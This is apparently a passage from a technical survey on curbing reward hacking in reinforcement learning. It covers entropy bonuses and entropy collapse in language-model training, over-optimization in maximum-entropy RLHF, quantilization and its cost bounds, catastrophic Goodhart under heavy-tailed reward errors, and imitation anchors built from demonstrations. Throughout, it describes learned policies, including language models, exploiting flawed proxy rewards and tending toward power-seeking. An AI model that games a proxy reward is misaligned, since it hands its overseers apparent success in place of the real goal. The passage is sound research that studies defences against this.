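The left side is the true reward that the policy earns. The first two terms on the right are exactly what training with an entropy bonus maximizes. The last term measures the size of the error and does not depend on the policy. Training therefore raises a guaranteed lower bound on the true reward, even when we don't know which actions the proxy is wrong about.

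The guarantee is weak unless the last term is small, and that term is at least as large as the biggest single error. In the worked example, if the exploit has a proxy reward of 1.0 and a true reward of zero, and α is 0.1, the best policy under the entropy bonus has a guaranteed true reward of 0.005. Its actual true reward is 0.033, because it takes the useful action less than 5% of the time. Always taking the useful action would give 0.7. If the proxy overstated the higher-scoring action by only 0.05, the guarantee would be 0.91.

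So the theorem covers small errors well but barely covers the large ones that reward hacking mostly involves. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that true and observed rewards always differ by a small amount, but rejected the assumption because all their examples violate it. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game circles a lagoon collecting points and loses every race.

In the multi-step version, the adversary's budget is an average over the states the policy itself visits. Eysenbach and Levine also cover changes in how the environment responds to actions. That part of the proof uses the logarithm of the reward, so rewards must be positive.

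### One coefficient, two outcomes

Most recent evidence about entropy bonuses comes from language models trained on problems with checkable answers. Their entropy tends to fall almost to zero during training, a loss of diversity that researchers call entropy collapse.

*Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral AI's first reasoning models, tests the bonus on a 3-billion-parameter model. When the model trained on mathematics alone, entropy fell despite the bonus. With the same coefficient on a mixture of mathematics and code, entropy exploded. The team dropped the bonus and instead loosened the clipping limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, which worked on both datasets. Telling the model in the prompt to "be as casual and as long as you want" also raised entropy.

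This instability is unsurprising, because entropy settles where the effects of the bonus and the reward balance, and the reward's effect depends on the data. Where the choice of token doesn't change the reward, only the bonus influences that choice. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) argues that different kinds of task put the same policy into different entropy regimes, so one global setting cannot suit a mixture of tasks. Its method estimates entropy separately for each group of answers to a prompt. It weakens positive training signals where entropy is low, to prevent overconfidence, and negative signals where entropy is high, to preserve exploration.

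*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on one or a few processors, describes a small search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 in the first version of the run and exploded in the next two. In the fourth version, loosening the upper clipping limit was not enough on its own.

### Why large vocabularies make it worse

Entropy explosions arise because the bonus rewards spreading probability over many irrelevant tokens more than moving it to one sensible alternative. Suppose a model is certain of its next token and moves 1% of the probability elsewhere. If that 1% goes to one sensible alternative, entropy rises to 0.056 nats. If it spreads evenly over 100,000 irrelevant tokens, entropy rises to 0.171 nats, which makes the bonus three times as large. With a 1% chance of an irrelevant token at each step, a 1,000-token answer would have only about a 1 in 23,000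 chance of containing none.

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument formally and shows an entropy bonus pushing a model to the uniform distribution. The logarithm in the entropy gradient amplifies the pull on huge numbers of near-zero probabilities. Lowering entropy is much better behaved, since it only moves negligible probabilities closer to zero. The paper's method therefore explores by lowering a conditional entropy.

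Shen derives a bound on what the bonus costs. If training with coefficient λ has nearly converged, the policy can fall short of the best possible reward by a term of up to

λ · T · ln( |A| / k^(1/T) ),

where T is the number of steps, |A| the number of actions at each step, and k the number of optimal action sequences. With a single optimal sequence the bound is λ·T·ln|A|. That is 230λ for a game with 10 actions and 100 steps, and about 11,500λ for a 1,000-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000. Most of this increase comes from the number of steps, as the logarithm keeps the effect of vocabulary size modest.

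In a synthetic test with 100,000 actions, the ordinary entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. This is a drawback in a new action space, where good actions may well be rare and there is no pretrained policy to narrow the search.

Shen's remedy, AEnt, computes entropy only over the model's more probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, so the bonus no longer rewards spreading probability over the rest. It also raises the bonus's coefficient when this clamped entropy falls below a set range and lowers the coefficient when the entropy rises above it. Shen compared AEnt with an ordinary fixed bonus and with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The methods' average scores over the six mathematics benchmarks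 follow.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary bonus | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| AEnt | 46.8% | 64.4% |

The gains are consistent but small. On one of the benchmarks, the 2024 AIME competition, AEnt's lead over plain GRPO is 2.5 points in both settings, or three more correct answers in 120 attempts. The ordinary bonus did save some processor time, though less than AEnt. In the first setting, plain GRPO took 57 hours to reach its best score, while the ordinary bonus reached that score in 49 hours and AEnt in 35. In the second setting, the times were 237, 215 and 186 hours, respectively.

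The bound does not fully explain why clamping works. In the main experiments, AEnt discards the least probable quarter or third of the vocabulary, and removing a third lowers ln|A| by only 0.4. Which tokens are removed probably matters more than how many. Shen justifies ignoring improbable tokens by arguing that a pretrained model is unlikely to rank an optimal token at the bottom. But an untrained head ranks its actions at random, so clamping would discard good and bad ones alike.

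### Steering entropy toward a target

Several newer methods measure entropy during training and intervene only when it leaves a chosen range. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus of this type on a 7-billion-parameter model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They measured the model's entropy on 1,000 prompts before training and used the result as a threshold. The bonus applies only while entropy is below the threshold, and its coefficient grows at every step below the threshold and shrinks above it. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and ended higher than in a run without a bonus, where it had leveled off early.

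This result bears on a debate about whether models can improve only by losing entropy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) schedules entropy over the course of training by varying the clipping limits. It cites a fitted law, R = −a·exp(H) + b, under which performance R can rise only as entropy H falls and reaches its ceiling when entropy reaches zero. The model of Jin and colleagues improved while its entropy stayed near its original level, so the law cannot hold in general.

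Higher entropy is not a reliable sign of a better model. Jin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between entropy and average score during training on mathematics. It was +0.42 on the 2024 AIME, +0.63 on an instruction-following test, −0.89 on a programming benchmark, and between −0.15 and +0.09 on the rest. The results for calibration were clearer. Ordinary training made the model more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. A positive entropy coefficient reduced this effect, and a negative one made it worse.

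Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, explain token by token why entropy falls. A token's surprisal is −ln π(token), and entropy is the average surprisal. If z is the token's score before the softmax, then

∂H/∂z = π(token) · (surprisal − H).

Raising a token's score raises entropy if the token's surprisal is higher than the current entropy, and lowers it if the surprisal is lower. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33 nats. The common token has a surprisal of 0.11 nats and the rare one 2.30. When a good answer is reinforced, nine times out of ten it contains the common token, and entropy falls a little. If rewards were unrelated to the choice of tokens, the many small decreases and few large increases would cancel exactly on average. In practice, good answers contain slightly more than their share of common tokens, so entropy gradually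 falls over training.

The correction is small because the imbalance is small. STARE takes the 10% most surprising tokens in above-average answers and multiplies their training signal by 1.1, but only while average entropy is below 0.3 nats. Without the entropy condition, a multiplier of 1.05 or more made entropy grow steadily to a level that harmed training, and a multiplier of 2 made it diverge. With the condition, any multiplier from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near the target.

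On a 7-billion-parameter model, STARE raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 49.1% to 54.4%. The baseline's entropy was near zero after 1,000 steps and its accuracy stopped improving, while the STARE run was still improving at 5,000 steps. For a model that used tools over several turns, STARE raised the score from 53.9% to 59.4%, but that model had already learned some tool use from about 2,000 demonstrations.

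Researchers do not agree on what causes entropy collapse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists clipping, model architecture and training dynamics among the existing explanations and adds another, a gradual degradation of the target distribution as variance accumulates. The methods above can help against collapse whichever explanation is right, but that does not mean they prevent exploitation. STARE strengthens surprising tokens in highly rewarded answers, and a newly discovered exploit is likely to consist of such tokens.

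### Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus

Experiments on mathematics problems with known answers show little about reward hacking. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested the entropy bonus with a reward that is easy to exploit, a learned model of human preference. They trained two open Pythia models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. They then measured how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

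For a summary y of a post x, with reward-model score r, the two versions of the training reward were

- KL penalty: r(x,y) − β·( ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) );
- entropy bonus: r(x,y) − (β/|y|)·ln π(y|x), where |y| is the length of the summary.

By the identity above, this is close to comparing a KL penalty toward a trusted model with one toward uniform choice. Training started from the trusted model, a Pythia model already fine-tuned on summaries. At 1 billion parameters, this model won 30–35% of comparisons.

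| Model | Regularizer | Learning rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | KL penalty, well tuned | 10⁻⁶ | about 50–55% wins |
| 1 billion | Entropy bonus, all coefficients | 10⁻⁶ | over-optimized |
| 1 billion | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | reasonably strong |
| 1 billion | None (coefficient zero) | 10⁻⁷ | about 50% wins |
| 2.8 billion | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | strong |
| 2.8 billion | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | over-optimized, no better than the starting model |

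At the lower learning rate, the smaller model did about as well with an entropy coefficient of zero as with an entropy bonus, so its good results came from the low learning rate and not the bonus. The larger model over-optimized even at this rate, although the KL penalty worked at a rate 20 times higher over the same number of steps.

Entropy also moved unexpectedly, declining and then stabilizing in successful runs but rising in over-optimized ones. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes reward hacking worse. A bonus for randomness could plausibly do this by rewarding the policy for leaving the region where the reward model is accurate. But the same correlation would also appear if entropy rose as a side effect once a model had drifted into strange text.

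To test this, they penalized entropy instead of rewarding it. The smaller model then avoided over-optimization and performed competitively, even at the higher learning rate where every entropy bonus had failed. The larger model either barely learned or over-optimized, depending on the coefficient. An entropy penalty also has no obvious use for an untrained head, because it would commit the policy to whatever it happened to try first.

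Çağatan and Akgün also tracked divergence from the starting model. With a well-tuned KL penalty, the divergence rose at first and then grew very slowly. With an entropy bonus, it kept growing almost linearly. The two model sizes ended at nearly the same divergence, but only the larger one had over-optimized, so no single divergence was safe for both. The KL penalty needed separate tuning for each model, and small changes in its coefficient could also lead to over-optimization.

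One possible explanation for the over-optimization was that individual updates were too large. The training algorithm clips updates, ignoring the gradient once an action's probability ratio moves more than a set fraction from 1. Çağatan and Akgün reduced that fraction from the usual 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 for the larger model, at its lowest learning rate, but the model still over-optimized. In the entropy runs, the divergence between successive policies grew during training, even in the runs that ended well, whereas under a KL penalty it stayed stable even in a run that over-optimized.

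The study covers one task and one model family, and its larger model is tiny by current standards. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that stronger models on harder tasks are less prone to this kind of over-optimization. The setting also differs from a new action space because these models began with good summaries and the bonus drew them away from those, while an untrained head has no good behavior to lose. But that good start should have made the task easier for any regularizer, and the bonus still failed to restrain the larger model.

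The entropy-regularized objective does work in a different form. Çağatan and Akgün show that adding length normalization and a target margin to it yields SimPO, a popular method that trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reference model. The margin is between the two answers in a pair. They attribute SimPO's success partly to the fixed dataset, which keeps training on existing answers. But SimPO can still over-optimize. When they used it to train the 1-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model over-optimized at every margin they tried, and more so with a larger margin. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, it performed well.

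## Quantilization

With an entropy bonus, a high enough reward can make any action almost certain. A quantilizer limits this by sampling from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one.

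### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base distribution D over actions, a fraction q and a proxy reward. It then works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by proxy reward.
2. Starting at the top, collect actions until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action overshoots, count only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Draw one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to the probability collected.

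*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the resulting distribution as Q(a) = D(a)/q for actions above the cutoff and zero for actions below it. The remaining probability goes to the action at the cutoff. When q is 1, Q equals the base distribution D. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that have nonzero probability under D.

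In the earlier example with a trusted reference, an exploit had a proxy reward of 1.0 and a probability of 0.001, and a useful action had a proxy reward of 0.7 and a probability of 0.5. If all other actions score lower, the top 10% of probability used by a quantilizer with q = 0.1 consists of 0.001 from the exploit and 0.099 from the useful action, so it takes the exploit 1% of the time. The KL penalty with β = 0.1 gave a similarly low rate, about 4%.

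If the exploit's proxy reward rises from 1 to 10 under the same KL penalty, the exploit becomes about 10³⁷ times as likely as the useful action. The quantilizer still takes the exploit 1% of the time, because it uses the reward only to rank actions.

### The cost bound

Let C(a) be the harm that action a does and the proxy reward ignores, and suppose it is never negative. Every action satisfies Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

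E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a)·C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·C(a) = E_D[C] / q.

A quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof does not depend on the proxy reward or the form of C, so the bound holds even for costs nobody has thought of. If C is 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for the rest, the bound limits the probability of a catastrophe.

The condition that C is never negative is easy to overlook. Some actions may be better than their proxy reward suggests, and their hidden benefits can cancel hidden harm in the base average. A quantilizer may then drop the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. Carey extends the guarantee to this case. If the base loses at most k on average and no single action has a hidden benefit above c, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most

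( k + (1 − q)·c ) / q.

With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, this is 0.1 when c is zero and 4.6 when c is 0.5. If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, Carey proves that only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee. If only losses are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain maximization, and a quantilizer in between has a weaker guarantee.

When the guarantee applies, no other method improves on it. Suppose a strategy makes one action t times as likely as the base does. An adversary who can distribute hidden costs freely, as long as they average k under the base, would put them all on that action, and the strategy's expected cost would be t·k. The worst case therefore depends only on the largest such ratio. Among strategies that keep every ratio at or below 1/q, the quantilizer gets the most proxy reward, because it makes the actions with the highest proxy reward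 1/q times as likely as the base does and drops the others.

The same argument rules out some similar methods. An algorithm that maximizes a weighted sum of reward and closeness to demonstrations can still settle on a single action. In a continuous action space, every single action has a base probability of zero. A controller that always outputs its best motor command therefore has no cost bound, so a quantilizer has to keep choosing commands at random.

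### A ceiling for each action

If the cutoff falls exactly between two actions, every action a quantilizer can take has a probability ratio of 1/q to the base. The average log ratio is then also ln(1/q), so

KL(Q‖D) = ln(1/q).

This is 2.3 nats for q = 0.1 and 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. (When the cutoff splits an action, the divergence is slightly lower.)

Another policy can be just as far from the base and far more dangerous, because a KL budget limits only the average log ratio. Imagine an exploit that the base takes one time in a million. A policy that takes it with probability p, and otherwise behaves like the base, has a divergence of about

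p·ln(p / 10⁻⁶) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p).

With a KL budget of 4.6 nats, a policy can take the exploit with probability p as high as 38%, while a quantilizer with the same divergence takes it at most 0.01% of the time. The policy can use all of its divergence to make one rare action more likely, but the quantilizer must spread the increase in probability over all the actions in the top 1%.

### Heavy-tailed errors

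The difference becomes extreme if rare reward errors can be enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly, as t grows, than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas normal distributions have light tails.

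Their central theorem uses a simple construction. Take the base policy, raise the total probability of scores above some high value t to c/t, and scale everything else down to fit. The raised scores all exceed t, so for large t they add at least about c to the average proxy reward. The KL cost is at most roughly

(c/t) · ln( 1 / Pr(score > t) ),

and with a heavy tail this goes to zero as t grows.

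Suppose the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, and c is 10. If t is one million, the new policy aims for a score above t one time in 100,000. This raises its average reward by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.0003 nats. If t is one billion, the divergence for the same gain is 0.0000004 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), the divergence would instead approach 10 nats as t grows.

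A policy this close to the base earns almost the same true reward as the base, provided the true reward has a light tail. Proxy reward grows without limit, but true reward does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. No choice of β prevents it. In the closed-form solution for the KL penalty, Z is the average of exp(R/β) under the base policy, which is infinite for every β when the reward has a heavy tail.

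A quantilizer blocks this construction. In the example, scores above one million have a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and q = 0.01 can raise that to at most 10⁻¹⁶. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) states the cost bound in terms of reward errors. If the average error under the base is at most c, the average overestimate in the top fraction f is at most c/f. This bound holds even with a heavy tail, as long as the average is finite.

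Limiting the damage does not guarantee an improvement, however. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among all actions scoring above a threshold, which is a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. They assume the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward does. As the threshold rises, the agent's expected true reward falls back to that of the base, because almost every action scoring above a very high threshold does so because of a large error.

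A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy reward equals the true reward plus a huge bonus for a random 1% of actions. The quantilizer's average true reward is 1.62 at q = 0.1, 1.72 at q = 0.05 and 1.33 at q = 0.02. At q = 0.01 it is zero, because the quantilizer then selects only actions with the bonus. The proxy reward keeps rising as q falls, so monitoring it would not reveal the drop in true reward. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same danger, a "knob" that seems to improve performance until a possibly sudden failure.

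Even light-tailed error does not guarantee safety if the error depends on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward but noisy only for mediocre actions. The highest-scoring actions are then mediocre ones whose scores were raised by noise, so raising the threshold eventually yields no gain, as with heavy tails.

Kwa and colleagues tested how heavy the tails of reward scores are in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's. The ambiguous result is more relevant here because an untrained head's output is closer to random tokens than to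 a chat model's text.

They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They therefore found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in those reward models, although the search covered a tiny part of the space. A reward with fixed limits, such as a pass-or-fail check, cannot have heavy tails, but this does not rule out the exploit in the 38% example, which doesn't need them.

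### Without a trusted base

The cost bound is useful only if the base distribution D rarely picks harmful actions. If one action in a million is catastrophic under D and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes a catastrophe at most one time in 10,000. But if D picks random calls to a new software interface, and 2% of them destroy something, the same q gives a bound of 0.02/0.01 = 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The quantilizer could in fact make a destructive call every time, because such calls can fill the entire top 1% if the reward function scores them highly.

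A larger q brings the bound back below 1. To keep the risk under 5%, q must be at least 0.4, so the quantilizer discards only the worst 60% of random calls. Most random calls to an interface accomplish nothing, and the top 40% will probably be little better.

An untrained head makes the conflict worse. If one random output in a million is competent, as before, q has to be around one in a million to choose mostly competent outputs, and the ceiling then allows every harmful output to become a million times as likely. If g is the share of actions under the base that are good, and b the share that are harmful but score highly, setting q to g + b leaves a risk of up to b/(g + b) of choosing a harmful action. Keeping that risk low requires b to be much smaller than g, so a small b is not enough by itself.

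Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their average error. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, proposes prompting a language model to describe what a good and capable person would do. It warns that the model might imitate someone who only believes they are good or, when q is very small, a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. Both proposals need human examples of the relevant actions, which may not exist for a new action space.

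People can also measure the harm rate of a distribution that they have no prior reason to trust. If they run 30,000 random calls in a sandbox and find no harm, they can be about 95% confident that the harm rate is below one in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the risk is then below 1%. Running this many trials is practical for many software tools but much less so for a physical robot. The estimate is valid only if the inspectors recognize harm and the sandbox behaves like the real system.

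MIRI also discusses the risk that an agent looking for a good enough result might build or hire a maximizer to get it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if delegation is rare in the base. In an interface whose purpose is to launch sub-agents, delegation is an ordinary action, so the base offers no protection against it.

### Choosing among states

Everitt and colleagues propose a quantilizer that needs no trusted policy. Its base distribution is uniform over states. The agent first moves at random until it has visited every state of its environment. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, goes there and stays.

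Their Theorem 23 limits the agent's regret, which is the true reward per step that it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem assumes that

- at most b of the N states are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward is wrong;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- it can stay in any state it likes;
- for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so that, for example, at least half of them pay 0.5 or more.

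The proof needs only a few lines. By the last assumption, at least (1 − δ)·N states pay δ or more. At most b of the states the agent chooses from are corrupt, and in the worst case these pay nothing. The expected true reward is therefore at least

δ · ( 1 − b / ((1 − δ)·N) ).

This is largest at δ = 1 − √(b/N), where it equals (1 − √(b/N))². In the long run, the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(b/N))².

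If 0.1% of states are corrupt, δ is 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, Everitt and colleagues show that regret can be close to 1 for an agent that maximizes observed reward, and also for one that tries to infer the true reward from what it observes.

With 2% of states corrupt, the bound is a usable 0.26, whereas the cost bound for random tool calls at q = 0.01 was uninformative. Most of the improvement comes from the assumption that good states are plentiful. It lets the agent choose from the top 14% of states instead of the top 1%, so at most 0.02/0.14, or about 14%, of the states it chooses from can be corrupt. If only one state in a million is worth reaching, the assumption fails and this advantage is lost.

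The assumptions about movement also exclude much of what people worry about in a new interface. They require that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so the theorem doesn't cover irreversible damage, such as deleting a database that has no backup. The initial wandering also takes the agent through every bad state at least once. The long-run average doesn't reflect this, because the effect of any finite amount of early harm on the average shrinks toward zero. The scheme therefore suits a simulator or a sandbox that people can reset, but is hard to justify on a live system.

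### When counting states makes sense

Choosing among states avoids the earlier problem, in which 99 of 100 actions lead to the same corrupt state, because that state counts only once. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) compares random actions to turning a steering wheel at random, and random outcomes to driving to a randomly chosen destination.

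States are also the more natural unit when the error depends on the outcome rather than the route to it. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits when the robot stands in the shower. The reward is wrong there no matter how the robot arrived, and someone who knows the house could plausibly say that few places short-circuit the sensor.

But engineers choose how states are described, just as they choose the list of actions. If a state includes a log file's contents, one corrupt outcome can become thousands of different states. Uniform choice also favors actions that lead to the largest number of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where far more distinct screens are possible after the player leaves the first room. An agent that picks its final screen at random will therefore tend to leave. They connect this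 tendency with power-seeking, meaning staying active and keeping options open. For an agent with software tools, administrator access probably makes many more final states reachable, so a uniform choice among them would favor getting that access.

Counting states is most defensible when people would recognize each state as a different outcome and someone has grounds for an upper bound on the number of corrupt states. The positions of a few objects on a table might meet these conditions, but the possible states of a file system do not, because any string can be a file.

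Most tasks also don't let an agent earn reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues explain that sampling among high-scoring policies fails as an extension to these tasks. If one corrupt state gives a high reward and an agent can reach it in many ways, most high-scoring policies may just be different routes to it. Their general version therefore requires the candidate policies to earn their rewards from separate sets of states. It has a similar regret bound, but the bound is weak when agents spend much of their time traveling, and Everitt and colleagues call the procedure unsuitable for practical use.

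### Candidates and steps

A quantilizer rarely has a full ranking of its actions, so in practice it draws about 1/q candidates from the base distribution for each decision, scores them and picks one near the top. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers this inefficient, because the number of candidates grows as 1/q while the selection pressure grows only as log(1/q). For example, finding a one-in-a-million output takes about a million draws per decision.

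Scoring can be dangerous as well as resource-intensive. If the only way to score a tool call is to run it, an agent with 100 candidates runs all 100. If 2% of calls are destructive, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them destroys something before the quantilizer chooses a call. The method needs a simulator or a model that predicts the reward without running the call.

Training a network to behave like a quantilizer would avoid the repeated sampling. A comment on the essay suggests training a student model on the selected outputs. But the cost bound is only guaranteed for the exact distribution Q, and a student can exceed it by giving too much probability to a single harmful action. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, one participant called how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

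Tasks with many steps are a harder problem. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of T steps can be up to (1/q)^T times as likely as the base to take a given sequence of actions, which is 10 billion times for q = 0.1 and 10 steps. If an exploit needs ten particular actions in a row, each with a base probability of 0.1, the base completes it once in 10 billion attempts, while the quantilizer may complete it every time without any single step looking unusual. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

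The growth is not always exponential. If the expected harm of a base action is at most c in every situation the agent could reach, then T steps of quantilizing cause a total expected harm of at most T·c/q. But even a trusted base distribution is seldom safe in every situation. Each selected step can move the agent somewhere the base almost never goes, where the base's ordinary behavior may be harmful.

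One remedy is to apply the ceiling to whole episodes by sampling about 1/q complete attempts and choosing among the best. Another is to divide a fixed ceiling among the steps. Keeping the total ratio at 100 requires a q of 0.63 at each of 10 steps, or 0.995 at each token of a 1,000-token answer, which discards only the worst 0.5% of the probability each time. Both remedies leave little room for learning something that the base almost never does.

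### Experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested their agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and the remaining tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, and with a softmax version that chooses actions more randomly. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last column gives the reward that choosing uniformly among the high-reward tiles should earn.

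| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

The quantilizer did much better than both alternatives, and with two or four goal tiles it earned about what the theory predicts. With one goal tile, all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, so they should have performed alike. The differences were too large for chance, so the agent presumably did not choose uniformly. Results also varied widely between runs, as one would expect from an agent that settles on one tile. The guarantee covers only the average, so an individual agent can still settle on the corrupt tile and stay there for good.

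Carey ran larger tests with human demonstrations in three games, each with a deliberately flawed proxy reward:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded its position to the right. Carey collected 901 demonstrations.
- In Hopper, a one-legged body has to move forward without falling. The proxy rewarded leaning forward, and there were 3,835 demonstrations.
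- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward subtracted a penalty for this trick. Carey used 380 demonstrations from a public dataset.

Each quantilizer was a network trained to imitate the top fraction q of the demonstrations, ranked by proxy reward, with q from 0.5 down to 0.01. In all three games, a reinforcement learner trained on the proxy earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than it did. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

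This is nearly the reverse of what the theory suggests. Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where the guarantee applies, because the trick there can only lower the true reward. A plausible reason for its poor result is lack of data, since the top 1% of 380 demonstrations is about four games. In Hopper, where the agent succeeded, the probability ceiling did not apply to its actions, because it took the average of the movements its network predicted for each joint instead of drawing one at random.

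These tests are weak evidence because they used small networks and only five training runs per setting. Every quantilizer also started from competent human play. Carey notes that Mishra and colleagues independently developed much the same method in 2017 for planning with a learned model of the environment, but that they did not analyze in much detail why it works.

Best-of-n sampling, a close relative of quantilization, has much more evidence behind it. It can output an action a only if at least one of the n draws produced it, which has probability at most n·D(a). Best-of-n therefore has the same ceiling on each action's probability, and the same cost bound, as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Its KL divergence from the base is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats for n = 100. At that n, its average choice is at the 99.0th percentile of the base, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer.

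The over-optimization curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured for best-of-n are the best available guide to how a quantilizer would behave at scale. True reward eventually fell as n increased, even though the base was sound and no answer's probability exceeded n times its base probability. Capping each action's probability limits how much harm selection can add, but someone still has to decide how hard to select, and the proxy reward doesn't show where true reward peaks.

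## Imitation anchors built from demonstrations

When no trusted policy exists for a new action space, people can sometimes make one by acting in that space themselves. They record demonstrations, train a network to predict the demonstrators' actions, and freeze a copy as the reference for reinforcement learning. The frozen network is an imitator. An imitation anchor is a penalty or loss that ties the policy being trained to the imitator or to the recordings. The imitator need not be skilled, but it can be trusted only if the demonstrators behaved acceptably and the network copied them faithfully.

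### Turning video into a reference policy

Demonstrations with recorded actions are expensive. Online video is plentiful, but it doesn't show which keys the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, overcame this problem for Minecraft, which their agent played through the ordinary human interface, choosing keys and mouse movements 20 times a second.

Paid contractors first recorded 1,962 hours of play, including every keypress and mouse movement. An inverse dynamics model trained on these recordings learned to infer an action from the video frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's effect. On held-out recordings, the model identified 90.6% of keypresses and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements. It then labeled about 70,000 hours of online video,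 and a second network, the imitator, learned to predict those labels from past frames alone. Later tests suggested that about 100 hours of contractor play, costing around $2,000, would have trained a good enough inverse dynamics model.

The imitator was human-like but weak. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

Faithful copying also depends on the output head. Suppose that in some situation demonstrators either walk forward and attack or walk left and drop an item, half the time each. A head that predicts each of the four keys separately can only learn to press each one half the time. It gives all 16 combinations the same probability, so seven times out of eight it does something no demonstrator did. Baker and colleagues therefore used one joint output with 8,641 options for the keys and whether the mouse moves, and another with 121 options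 for the mouse movement.

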